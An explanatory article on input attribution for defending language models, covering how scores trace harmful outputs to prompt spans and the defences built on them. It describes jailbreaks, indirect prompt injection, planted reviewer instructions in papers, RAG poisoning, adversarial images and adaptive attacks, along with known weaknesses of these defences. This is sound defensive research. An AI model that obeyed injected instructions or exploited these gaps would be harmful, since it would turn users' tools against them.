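# Tracing a Harmful Model Output to the Input Tokens Responsible, and Acting on the Result

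## What input attribution is, and how acting on it differs from explaining with it

Input attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a language model's input contributed to a particular output. The input can range from a one-line question to hundreds of pages combining the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages and emails. When the output is bad, attribution can be used to look for the passage that caused it.

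Google's AI Overviews, the model-written answers that appear with search results, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to a user whose cheese would not stick. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the suggestion came from a joke Reddit comment among the texts the model answered from. Finding that comment is an input attribution problem. Input attribution covers only the text given to the model when it answers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) separates it from two related problems, finding the internal concepts that drove an output and finding the training examples that resemble that output.

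### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes attention as helping the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Each layer updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, weighting some more heavily than others.

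The vector at the last position, after the last of these layers, determines the next token. Call it $h$. The model holds a vector $W_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and the product of the two is a raw score, the logit:

$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y$$

Exponentiating every logit and dividing each result by their total turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, so a researcher can calculate how likely a given response was and how much less likely it becomes when the input changes.

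An attribution score is a number for how much one piece of input contributed to a chosen output. The chosen output, or whatever stands in for it, is the target. For a single token at position $i$ and a target token $y$, Madsen and colleagues define the score as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the full input and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the same input with something that represents absence in place of token $i$. If the target's logit is 7 on the full input and 4 without the token, the token scores 3. A negative score means that the token was holding the output back.

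Single tokens are often too small to be useful, so many methods score spans, which are runs of tokens treated as one unit. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sentences of a prompt for their influence on chosen sentences of the response. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) works with agents, which are models that can call tools such as a search engine or a mailbox. It treats everything returned by one tool call as a span and scores that span's influence on the action the agent proposes next.

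Some attribution scores don't come from changing the input and observing the effect. Rezaee and colleagues train a second model on observed prompts and responses, and describe their attribution as observational rather than causal. Kim and colleagues use the word "causal", but only to mean that they remove a span of the input and measure how far the probability of the action falls.

### Three ways harmful text gets in

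In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Jailbreaks have become harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but some still succeed.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the attack and attributed it to applications that blur the line between data and instructions. NIST gives the same cause and adds that the victim is often the user.

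Knowledge corruption is an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents from a collection and uses them to answer questions. The attacker plants false documents in the collection so that a chosen question gets a chosen wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack and reported a 90% success rate with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions.

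Academic publishing offers a fairly harmless example of injection. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) cites a Nikkei investigation which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, some in white or tiny type, telling any language model reviewing the paper to be positive. A human referee doesn't notice the hidden text, but the model reads it along with the rest of the paper.

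The differences between these attacks matter when someone wants to remove the offending text. An injected instruction usually doesn't belong in the document, so removing it does the user little harm. In a jailbreak, the offending text may be most of what the user typed, and removing it may leave no innocent request. A corrupted document may be a false article that looks ordinary and contains no instructions, so, as the *AttnTrace* paper points out, a tool built to locate injected instructions won't work against it.

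### Explaining an output and changing the next one

Attribution research has mostly aimed to explain outputs by showing people which words mattered. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution, which includes input attribution, was the most popular kind, used by 70.6%. Yet 44.1% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who like these tools, so the real habits may be worse.

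Sloppy checking does limited harm when a person reviews the score before it has any consequence. Forensic use still works this way. In *AttnTrace*, the defender starts with a bad output, perhaps one that a user reported or a fact-checking system caught, and then looks for the texts responsible. A person can then check whether the result makes sense.

*CausalArmor* instead computes scores while the agent's action is still only a proposal. If a tool result appears to be driving the action more than the user's request is, the system rewrites that result and has the agent decide again. This is an intervention, meaning a change made because of the scores. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its work by the actions it makes possible, but defines those actions as decisions by humans. An automatic guard goes further, because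 no person can catch an implausible attribution before the edit happens.

An explanation has to describe what the model did, while an intervention has to change what the model does next without disrupting ordinary users too much. Attribution scores can easily be good enough for one purpose but not the other. If a malicious sentence and three harmless ones next to it all score highly, a reader will see which one is responsible, but a program that deletes all four may also delete the flight number the user asked for. If there are two malicious sentences and only one scores highly, the explanation is incomplete but correct as far as it goes, yet deleting that sentence may not prevent the harmful output.

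Orgad and colleagues ask for targeted effects that do not degrade a model's other capabilities. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to first specify which actions an explanation is supposed to support. This matters because attribution scores good enough to decide whether to refuse a request may be far too coarse to decide which sentence to cut.

### Faithful to what?

People usually define a faithful attribution informally as one that reflects the model's actual reasoning, but this is hard to test. Madsen and colleagues instead use a testable definition, in which an attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a stated family of changes and a tolerance $\xi$. The attribution must meet two conditions.

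The first is agreement. The scores must predict the effects of the changes. If $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change in the target's logit that the scores imply, and $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change that actually occurs, then

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi$$

Suppose two sentences in a prompt each score 2, and the tolerance is 0.5. Deleting either one lowers the logit by 2.1, which is within tolerance. Deleting both should lower it by 4 if the scores add, but it actually falls by 9, because each sentence had partly made up for the loss of the other. The scores are therefore faithful only for single deletions, and calling a method "faithful" means very little without specifying the changes it was tested on.

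The second condition is validity, meaning that the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. Madsen and colleagues built their own model, Steerling-8B, partly to satisfy this condition. Its training replaces random tokens with a special mask token and has the model reconstruct them, so inputs with masked tokens resemble its training data. An ordinary next-token predictor isn't trained this way, so when a word is replaced with zeros or random tokens, the measured effect partly reflects how the model responds to an unusual input.

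The common methods all have trouble meeting these standards. Gradients tend to fail agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and deleting a word is not a tiny change. Removal methods tend to fail validity, though that judgment seems too harsh when the removed span is large. A prompt with one email taken out is just a prompt with fewer emails, which ordinary training plausibly covers.

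The conditions also differ in importance between the two uses. An explanation should show what a token did in the original run, and the model's reaction to a half-blank input is poor evidence of that. But if someone is about to delete the token, that reaction matters, however strange, because the model will receive the half-blank input. For an intervention, the most important condition is therefore that the attribution tests the exact edit that will be made. Validity still matters, since a model given an unfamiliar input may produce nonsense, which the user would then see.

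Faithfulness is not enough either. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation can be correct but too coarse to help. For example, it may be accurate to name a forty-page document as the source of a bad answer, but that doesn't show which part to cut.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two older and simpler measures do much of the work in practice. They come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its answer on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the text that an attribution method picked out. Then

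$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the answer's probability falls when the chosen text is removed. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when *only* the chosen text remains, so a low value is good. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence is 35% without the chosen phrases and 90% with only those phrases. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, both of which look good.

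DeYoung and colleagues also report the score for a random choice of words, as a baseline for judging the others. They distinguish faithful choices, which are words that moved the model, from merely plausible ones, which look right to people but may not have moved it. On film reviews, attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many perturbed inputs. But deleting the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random choice). The same distinction matters in security work, where a sentence that reads like an order will attract suspicion whether or not the model acted on it.

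DeYoung and colleagues describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question, and the worry about validity applies to both of their measures. It is probably more serious for sufficiency, because the input that remains may be a few disconnected words.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

A text can be necessary for an output without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. The *TracLLM* paper gives an example of the first case. A user asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another states that Bob is taller than Charlie. Each text is necessary but not sufficient for inferring that Alice is taller than Charlie, so deleting either one should prevent that answer unless the model guesses it.

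In the other example, the user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text gives the date as ordinary information, and another is a planted instruction to answer with that same date. Either text will produce the answer without the other, so each is sufficient but not necessary. Deleting either one alone hardly changes the output, so a method that scores each text this way will give both a score near zero and may miss the attack.

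A correct release date harms nobody, but both texts could instead be malicious, or an attacker could plant five false documents, any one of which is enough to produce a harmful output. Pointing to one of the five explains how the output could have been produced, but deleting only that one leaves four that can still produce it. To stop an output, a defender has to break every set of texts that would be enough to produce it, though removing one member may be enough to break a set. High comprehensiveness for the deleted text as a whole is therefore closer to what a defender needs than a good sufficiency value.

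### What counts as a safety failure

A safety failure is a harmful output or action that still occurs after the intervention, however accurate the attribution was. For example, it is a safety failure if the agent still sends the stolen file.

Needless damage to harmless requests has to be measured separately from safety failures, because a system that refuses everything has no safety failures but is useless. Kim and colleagues call this problem the over-defense dilemma. Defences that inspect and clean everything can make attacks succeed less often, but they slow the agent and disrupt ordinary tasks, and in most real use no attack is under way. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and benign utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody is attacking.

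Unfaithful attribution scores can cause a safety failure, for example when they miss the malicious text and the edit changes something else. But scores that are badly wrong about individual words may still point to the right email, and deleting the whole email removes the malicious instruction. Even accurate scores don't guarantee safety, because they may correctly predict the effect of each deletion on its own and still miss a second sufficient cause. And if an agent has already written the injected goal into its own reasoning, Kim and colleagues warn that it can produce the attacker's command again after the injected text is removed.

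## Choosing which output to explain and which pieces of input to score

Scoring an input requires first choosing a target, which is the part of the output to explain, and deciding how to divide the input into pieces. A poor choice of either can ruin the result, however good the scoring method is. If the target is the word "Sure" at the start of a harmful reply, the scores show what led the model to write "Sure", which may have little to do with why the rest is harmful. If each piece contains several sentences, no scoring method can identify which sentence was responsible.

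### The full response as the target

The obvious target is the harmful text itself. Its probability becomes tiny for a long text, so researchers usually add up the logarithms of its next-token probabilities:

$$\log P(Y \mid C) = \sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} \log P(y_t \mid C, y_{<t})$$

Here $C$ is the whole input, $Y$ is the response, $|Y|$ is its length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Kim and colleagues score a span $X$ by how far this sum falls without it:

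$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and removing a paragraph lowers each to 0.8. The probability of the whole response falls by less than 0.00003, which looks negligible, but its natural logarithm falls by about 11.8. Wang and colleagues use the plain probability in TracLLM, which is workable when the target is a short answer. When a model doesn't reveal probabilities, they generate a new output from the changed input and measure how much its wording overlaps with the original.

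Explaining the full response covers all the harmful text, but it also covers a lot of harmless text. Greetings, grammar and formatting all add to the sum, so an input span can score highly for influencing the reply's style. Scoring also has to wait for the full response, so this option suits an investigation better than a guard that has to act quickly.

### Correcting for length

Longer outputs tend to give larger differences because there are more terms to add up. If removing an email lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the email scores 2 for a 20-token output and 20 for a 200-token output, though its effect on each token is the same. Kim and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens:

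$$\bar{\Delta}_X(Y) = \frac{\Delta_X(Y)}{|Y|}$$

Both outputs now give 0.1. The correction matters when a defender applies one threshold to many outputs. It can't change which span ranks highest for a single output, because it divides every span's score by the same number. For the same reason, it doesn't affect CausalArmor's default test, which only checks whether a tool result scores higher than the user's request. It does matter once an operator adds a margin to make that test stricter or more lenient.

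Averaging can also hide a small but dangerous change. Suppose an injected instruction affects only the recipient's address in a command to send an email, and removing the instruction lowers the log-probability of that address by 20. The average drop per token is 2 if the command has 10 tokens but 0.4 if it has 50, so a threshold of 1 would catch the short command and miss the long one. Scoring only the address would avoid this, but the defender would have to know which part of the command to suspect.

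### Cheaper and narrower targets

The first token of the response is much cheaper to work with. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, use it to study why a particular jailbreak worked. They take a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then look for the smallest set of changes to the model's internal vectors that makes it refuse the jailbreak too. Generating a full response after every candidate change would be too slow, so they compare the probabilities of the first output token:

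$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_v p_o(v) \log \frac{p_o(v)}{p_j(v)}$$

where $p_o(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ after the original request and $p_j(v)$ is its probability after the jailbreak. The result is zero when the two distributions match. With this target, six changes on average were enough to restore refusal in a Llama chat model.

Another shortcut is to score the prompt against a stock agreeing reply, as the jailbreak defence Token Highlighter does. This needs no generated response, but it assumes that the attack works by getting the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Indirect prompt injections often don't work this way, because the model may not refuse the injected instruction in the first place.

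For agents, a tool call is a better target than either, since the call usually does the damage. Kim and colleagues compute scores only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, and allow searches and reads without scoring them. Targeting tool calls can miss false answers or dangerous advice, which may not involve one.

A contrast between two outputs can be more informative than one output. In its simplest form, the target is

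$$\log P(Y_{\text{comply}} \mid C) - \log P(Y_{\text{refuse}} \mid C)$$

The word "insulin" in a question makes any reply that mentions insulin more likely, whether the reply helps or refuses. Subtracting one reply's log-probability from the other's removes much of that shared effect and leaves whatever pushes the model towards one reply over the other. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues) uses this kind of difference to find the tokens that favour a preferred output over a dispreferred one, then uses them to steer the model.

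Finding a suitable second output is difficult. Kumar and Ahuja start with a matched pair of requests, but a real jailbreak comes without a plain version of the request. For an agent under prompt injection, the natural comparison is the action the user wanted, but a guard may not have that information.

### When the attack leaves the first token unchanged

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows how a first-token target can fail. The paper covers models that read images as well as text. The attacker alters an image, often too slightly for people to notice, to make the model give a chosen response. These models turn an image into a sequence of token embeddings, so the attribution problem resembles the one for text.

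Zhang and colleagues began by replacing short runs of image tokens with zeros, one run at a time. Replacing most runs had little effect on the attack's success rate, but replacing a few reduced it sharply. A defender who could find those few tokens could leave the rest of the image unchanged.

A cheap way to look for them is to measure how fast the first output token's probability changes as each image token's embedding changes slightly. But suppose the model's normal reply and the attacker's chosen reply both begin with "I". If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, the gradient for the predicted token $\tau$ is

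$$\nabla \log p_\tau = \nabla z_\tau - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

When the model is almost certain of "I", $p_\tau$ is close to 1 and the sum is close to $\nabla z_\tau$, so the two terms nearly cancel for every image token. The remainder mostly reflects the model's ordinary preference for starting with "I" and gives little information about the attack.

Zhang and colleagues instead score each image token by its effect on $h_1$, the last-layer vector from which the model computes the first output token:

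$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{e_j} \| h_1 \|_2 \big\|_2$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of image token $j$. The inner norm is the length of $h_1$, so the score measures how sensitive that length is to a small change in $e_j$. Computing it requires no guess about what the attacker wants the model to write. They prove that the ranking approximately matches the one from the full response. The proof assumes that the direction in $h_1$ that drives the later tokens is roughly the direction of $h_1$ itself. I see no general reason for that to hold, so I give more weight to the experiments than to the theorem.

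The defence sets the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens to zero before the model generates its response. On three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, it cut the average success rate of one family of attacks from between 90.5% and 99.6% to at most 1.6%. Changing the target from a probability to a hidden state had a smaller benefit. Among attacks that changed the first token, 0.91% succeeded after masking with either score. Among those that didn't, 30.91% succeeded with the probability-based score and 24.55% with the hidden-state score.

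Results were similar for two published jailbreaks that steer the start of the reply. The first succeeded 97.69% of the time with no defence, 31.54% with the probability-based score and 20.19% with the new one. The second succeeded 71.54%, 13.08% and 7.88% of the time, respectively. So the older score is less accurate in these cases but still useful, and the new one only partly fixes the problem.

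The masking also lowered one model's score on a general test of image understanding, with Qwen2-VL-7B falling from 62.3 to 56.8. Adaptive attacks, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of the defence, had highest success rates of 19.09% and 31.82% at two limits on how much the image could change, compared with 82.73% and 68.18% without the defence.

Zhang and colleagues tested only image tokens, but the cancellation depends on the model being nearly certain of its first token, which also happens with text. Comparing whole distributions, as Kumar and Ahuja do, wouldn't necessarily help. A refusal and a harmful answer can both start with "I", and if nearly all the probability in both distributions is on that token, the difference between them is close to zero.

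### How finely to cut the input

Single tokens allow the smallest edits, but scoring them by removal is slow. Wang and colleagues cut documents averaging 11,214 words into 100-word passages. Removing each passage in turn and measuring the effect took 192 seconds per output. At the same rate, removing one word at a time would take more than five hours. Gradient methods largely avoid this delay because they can score every token together.

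Scoring single tokens splits up the meaning of a phrase. Take the instruction "Please reply only in French". The model will probably still reply in French if "please" or "only" is deleted, so those words score near zero, while "French" scores highly. But deleting "French" leaves the fragment "Please reply only in", which the model has to interpret somehow.

Splitting the input into sentences usually keeps each instruction in one piece. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue for analysing a model's written reasoning sentence by sentence. They found that a few sentences, typically ones that plan or backtrack, have an outsized influence on what follows. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score pieces of reasoning by their effect on the log-probability of later pieces. The number of model runs their method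 needs is proportional to the number of pieces, so if sentences average 20 tokens, scoring sentences instead of individual tokens takes roughly one-twentieth as many runs.

Token scores can be combined into sentence scores by adding or averaging, but the two methods can produce different rankings. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains one token that scores 5 and nine that score zero, while every token in a harmless 100-token passage scores 0.08. Adding gives the sentence 5 and the passage 8, so the harmless passage ranks first. Averaging gives them 0.5 and 0.08, so the sentence ranks first. But averaging would give a much longer sentence a low score even if it contained the same high-scoring token.

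Passages of equal length avoid this bias, but their boundaries can fall in the middle of an instruction, and they contain more harmless text. Wang and colleagues planted three malicious instructions in each document of one dataset, and removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest cut attack success from 77% to 3%. But in their tests with three planted instructions, about a third of the chosen passages contained none of the planted text, and even a correctly chosen passage usually includes some of the original document.

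CausalArmor scores whole tool results. There are few of them, and the software already records where each one starts and ends. Deleting a suspicious result would also remove whatever the user needed from it, so CausalArmor rewrites it instead.

The best unit to score therefore depends on which edits the defender can make. If the only option is to drop a whole email, scoring each of its words adds computation without changing the decision. If the defender can cut a single sentence, it makes sense to find the responsible email first and then score only its sentences.

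### When the prompt acts through the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an injected instruction may cause a harmful action by shaping that reasoning. By the time the model writes the action, its reasoning may already contain the plan to forward a file, so the email containing the instruction has little further direct effect, and scores that count only direct effects will miss it.

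Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, using a task where Qwen-3 8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text. They compared correct answers given directly with correct answers given after written reasoning. With reasoning, the share of attribution that reached the input fell from 19% to 7%. They also ranked the input tokens alone. The share of tokens known to matter that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%, so reasoning made this ranking worse too.

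Removing the email has a similar problem if the reasoning stays in place. Kim and colleagues include the reasoning for the current step in their target, so the score also captures the email's effect on that reasoning. Reasoning from earlier steps can still carry the injected goal, and CausalArmor erases that reasoning after detecting an attack.

A more general solution is to pass influence back through the generated text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE. It starts with any ordinary attribution method and scores every generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of piece $j$ for generated piece $i$, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and turns the rest into shares that sum to one:

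$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

These shares form a graph, with each link running from an earlier piece to a later one. CAGE multiplies the shares along every path from the prompt to the output and adds up the paths. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the total is

$$T = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose an agent's reasoning gets 20% of its influence from the user's request and 80% from a web page. Its action gets 10% directly from the request, 10% directly from the page and 80% from the reasoning. Direct scores make the request and the page look equally important. CAGE gives the request $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.26$ and the page $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74$, which identifies the page as the main source.

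Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE improved this measure of faithfulness by 11% on average on multi-step questions and fact retrieval, and by 16% on arithmetic problems. The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract is for a different measure, of how evenly the scores cover the sentences known to matter. CAGE scored better in every faithfulness comparison in the main experiments, though sometimes by a tiny margin. None of the tests involved harmful outputs, so it is uncertain how much CAGE would help a defender.

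Removing negative scores keeps the calculation stable but discards information that matters for safety. For example, a developer's instruction to refuse dangerous requests should oppose a harmful output, but CAGE can't show this. The shares also sum to one even when the input had little effect, so a span's high share doesn't by itself show that removing that span would prevent the output.

Pan and colleagues object that CAGE requires a lot of computation and works only at the level of sentences. Their method, FlashTrace, scores individual tokens and handles a span of output tokens in one pass. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a second pass, which traces those tokens back to earlier text. Even one extra pass improved faithfulness, and the method ran more than 130 times faster than existing ones.

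*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of each score, so a token can count for or against a fixed response. On tests that hide a relevant passage in a long text, it recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace did.

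## Scoring tokens by gradients

Once a defender has chosen a target and divided up the input, gradients usually take the least computation of any scoring method. The model processes the prompt and computes the target. A backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training, then works back through the layers to calculate how fast the target changes as each token's embedding changes. One backward pass covers every token in the prompt. It requires the model's weights, so a customer who can access a model only through a company's servers normally can't run one.

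Let $F$ be the target, such as the log-probability of a response, and let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. If that embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$F(e_i + \delta) \approx F(e_i) + \delta^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} F$$

The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} F$ is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and there are two common ways to turn it into a single score. The gradient norm is its length:

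$$s_i = \| \nabla_{e_i} F \|_2$$

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

$$s_i = e_i^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} F$$

Setting $\delta = -e_i$ in the approximation shows that this second score estimates how far the target would fall if the token's embedding became zero. The norm instead measures how fast the target changes when the embedding moves in the direction of steepest change, which may not be the direction of any edit the defender is considering.

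Ranking tokens by gradient norm can give a different order than ranking them by the dot product of gradient and embedding. For example, suppose token A has embedding $(2, 1)$ and gradient $(3, -4)$, while token B has embedding $(1, 2)$ and gradient $(0, 3)$. A has the larger gradient norm (5 versus 3), but B has the larger dot product (6 versus 2). The dot product is the better score for choosing which token to erase.

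The norm also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a word that makes the model more likely to comply from one that makes it more likely to refuse. In a jailbreak, the word "bomb" may have a large gradient because it makes the model more likely to refuse, and weakening that word might help the attacker.

### When the gradient vanishes

Both scores can fail completely when the target has stopped responding to small changes, a condition called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a one-variable example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017):

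$$f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x,\, 0)$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Yet setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Probabilities flatten more gradually but have the same problem. The S-shaped logistic curve turns a score of 6 into a probability of 0.998, where its slope is about 0.0025. Gradient times input then predicts that setting the score to zero would lower the probability by 0.015, but the probability would actually fall by almost 0.5.

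An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), found that whole networks, not only single units, saturate on many inputs. This is a problem for a defender when a prompt pushes the model towards a harmful reply much harder than necessary. Slightly weakening any one word then changes nothing, so every word gets a low score.

Integrated gradients repair this by measuring the gradient at many points between the real input and a baseline, an input chosen to represent absence. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest embeddings of all zeros. If $e$ stands for all the embeddings in the prompt and $e'$ for the baseline, the score of token $i$ is

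$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of zero, $x$ moves from 0 to 2 as $\alpha$ moves from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change that removal would cause.

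With the exact integral, the scores of all the tokens add up to $F(e) - F(e')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral using a finite number of points, so comparing the total score with this difference checks the approximation. If the two are far apart, the calculation needs more points.

However, completeness only describes the effect of removing everything at once, which defenders rarely want to do. Two planted sentences that are each enough to cause the output can be modeled as $f(x_1 + x_2)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The plain gradient is zero for both, and deleting either one alone has no effect. Integrated gradients give each sentence 0.5, which correctly marks both for deletion.

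Integrated gradients can also miss a cause. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is smaller along the whole path. Yet deleting either input would reduce the output to zero. A defender who could delete only $x_2$ would wrongly conclude that doing so would have no effect.

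### What the choice of baseline costs

A baseline has to represent missing information, but any particular value may carry information of its own. The article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a medical model that uses blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would get a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. In images, a black baseline similarly hides the importance of black pixels.

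No ordinary word has an embedding of exactly zero, so a zero baseline rarely hides a token in text completely. But if a defender used a real token, such as a padding token, as the baseline, any copy of that token in the prompt would score zero. Averaging over several baselines helps, but it takes more computation and the defender must choose which baselines to average.

A more serious drawback for language models is that the points along the path aren't text. An embedding halfway between "French" and zero usually corresponds to no token, so integrated gradients have the same validity problem as other methods that feed a model unusual inputs. If the defender plans to delete a sentence, the path can't represent that edit either, because it connects two prompts of equal length and the edited prompt will be shorter. A baseline of zeros makes most sense when the planned edit also moves embeddings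 towards zero.

Integrated gradients also takes longer to run. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that it needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, while the two quick scores need one each. That may be acceptable for investigating a bad output afterwards, but for a chatbot that has to check every message, it is a strong reason to use the plain gradient despite its faults.

### Token Highlighter

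Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) made that choice in *Token Highlighter*, a jailbreak defence that edits the user's prompt in four steps before the model answers it.

It begins with the stock reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." If $y$ is that reply and $x$ is the prompt's embeddings, the defence computes the affirmation loss:

$$L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

A low loss means the model is likely to agree. The defence computes the gradient norm of this loss for every token in the prompt, ranks the tokens and selects the top 25%. It then multiplies the embeddings of the selected tokens by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and has the model answer the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues call this soft removal, since $\beta = 0$ would replace the embeddings with zeros. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

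Saturation is probably less of a problem here than it might seem, because a model seldom gives one exact eight-word sentence a probability near 1, so the target's probability can usually still increase. The results also barely depend on the target's wording. Using either of two other stock replies, one of them just "Here is", changed average attack success on Vicuna by at most 0.003.

The norm is an odd match for the edit, though. Soft removal moves an embedding by $-(1-\beta)e_i$, so for a small edit the predicted fall in $\log P(y \mid x)$ is

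$$(1-\beta)\, e_i^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} \log P(y \mid x)$$

This is gradient times input, multiplied by a constant. Ranking by that score would have used the same backward pass and kept the sign. But with $\beta = 0.3$ the embedding loses 70% of its length, which is a large edit, so it is uncertain which score would work better.

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection, turned each into a jailbreak with six attack methods, and tested the defence on the results. GCG adds a string found by automated search. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP rewrite the request automatically, AIM puts it inside a fixed role-play, and Manyshot puts invented conversations in front of it. A separate safety model judged whether each response was harmful. To measure usefulness, they gave the defended model the 805 ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and had GPT-4 compare its responses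 with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the defended model won.

On Vicuna, Token Highlighter reduced average attack success from 0.730 to 0.142 and the win rate from 0.772 to 0.698. One competing defence reached 0.132, but its win rate was only 0.301. Among the defences that kept the model useful, Hu and colleagues name Gradient Cuff as the best alternative, with attack success of 0.243. However, in the appendix to the extended version, which Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) posted before the conference, Gradient Cuff's results on the six attacks average 0.408. Both figures are higher than Token Highlighter's.

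Adaptive attacks did only slightly better than ordinary ones against the defence. The two that Hu and colleagues designed raised attack success by 0.10 and 0.04 on Vicuna, and by 0.02 and 0.01 on LLaMA-2. The small increases are encouraging, but researchers testing their own defence may not attack it as hard as others would.

### Choosing the right tokens, or weakening any tokens

A fall in attack success doesn't show that the gradients found the right tokens. Jailbreaks can be fragile, and weakening a random part of the prompt might break them too. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a control that applied soft removal to randomly selected tokens. These are the results on Vicuna:

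| Measure | No defence | Random tokens | High-gradient tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| AutoDAN success | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| PAIR success | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| TAP success | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Manyshot success | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| AIM success | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average attack success | 0.730 | 0.550 | 0.142 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 0.772 | 0.743 | 0.698 |

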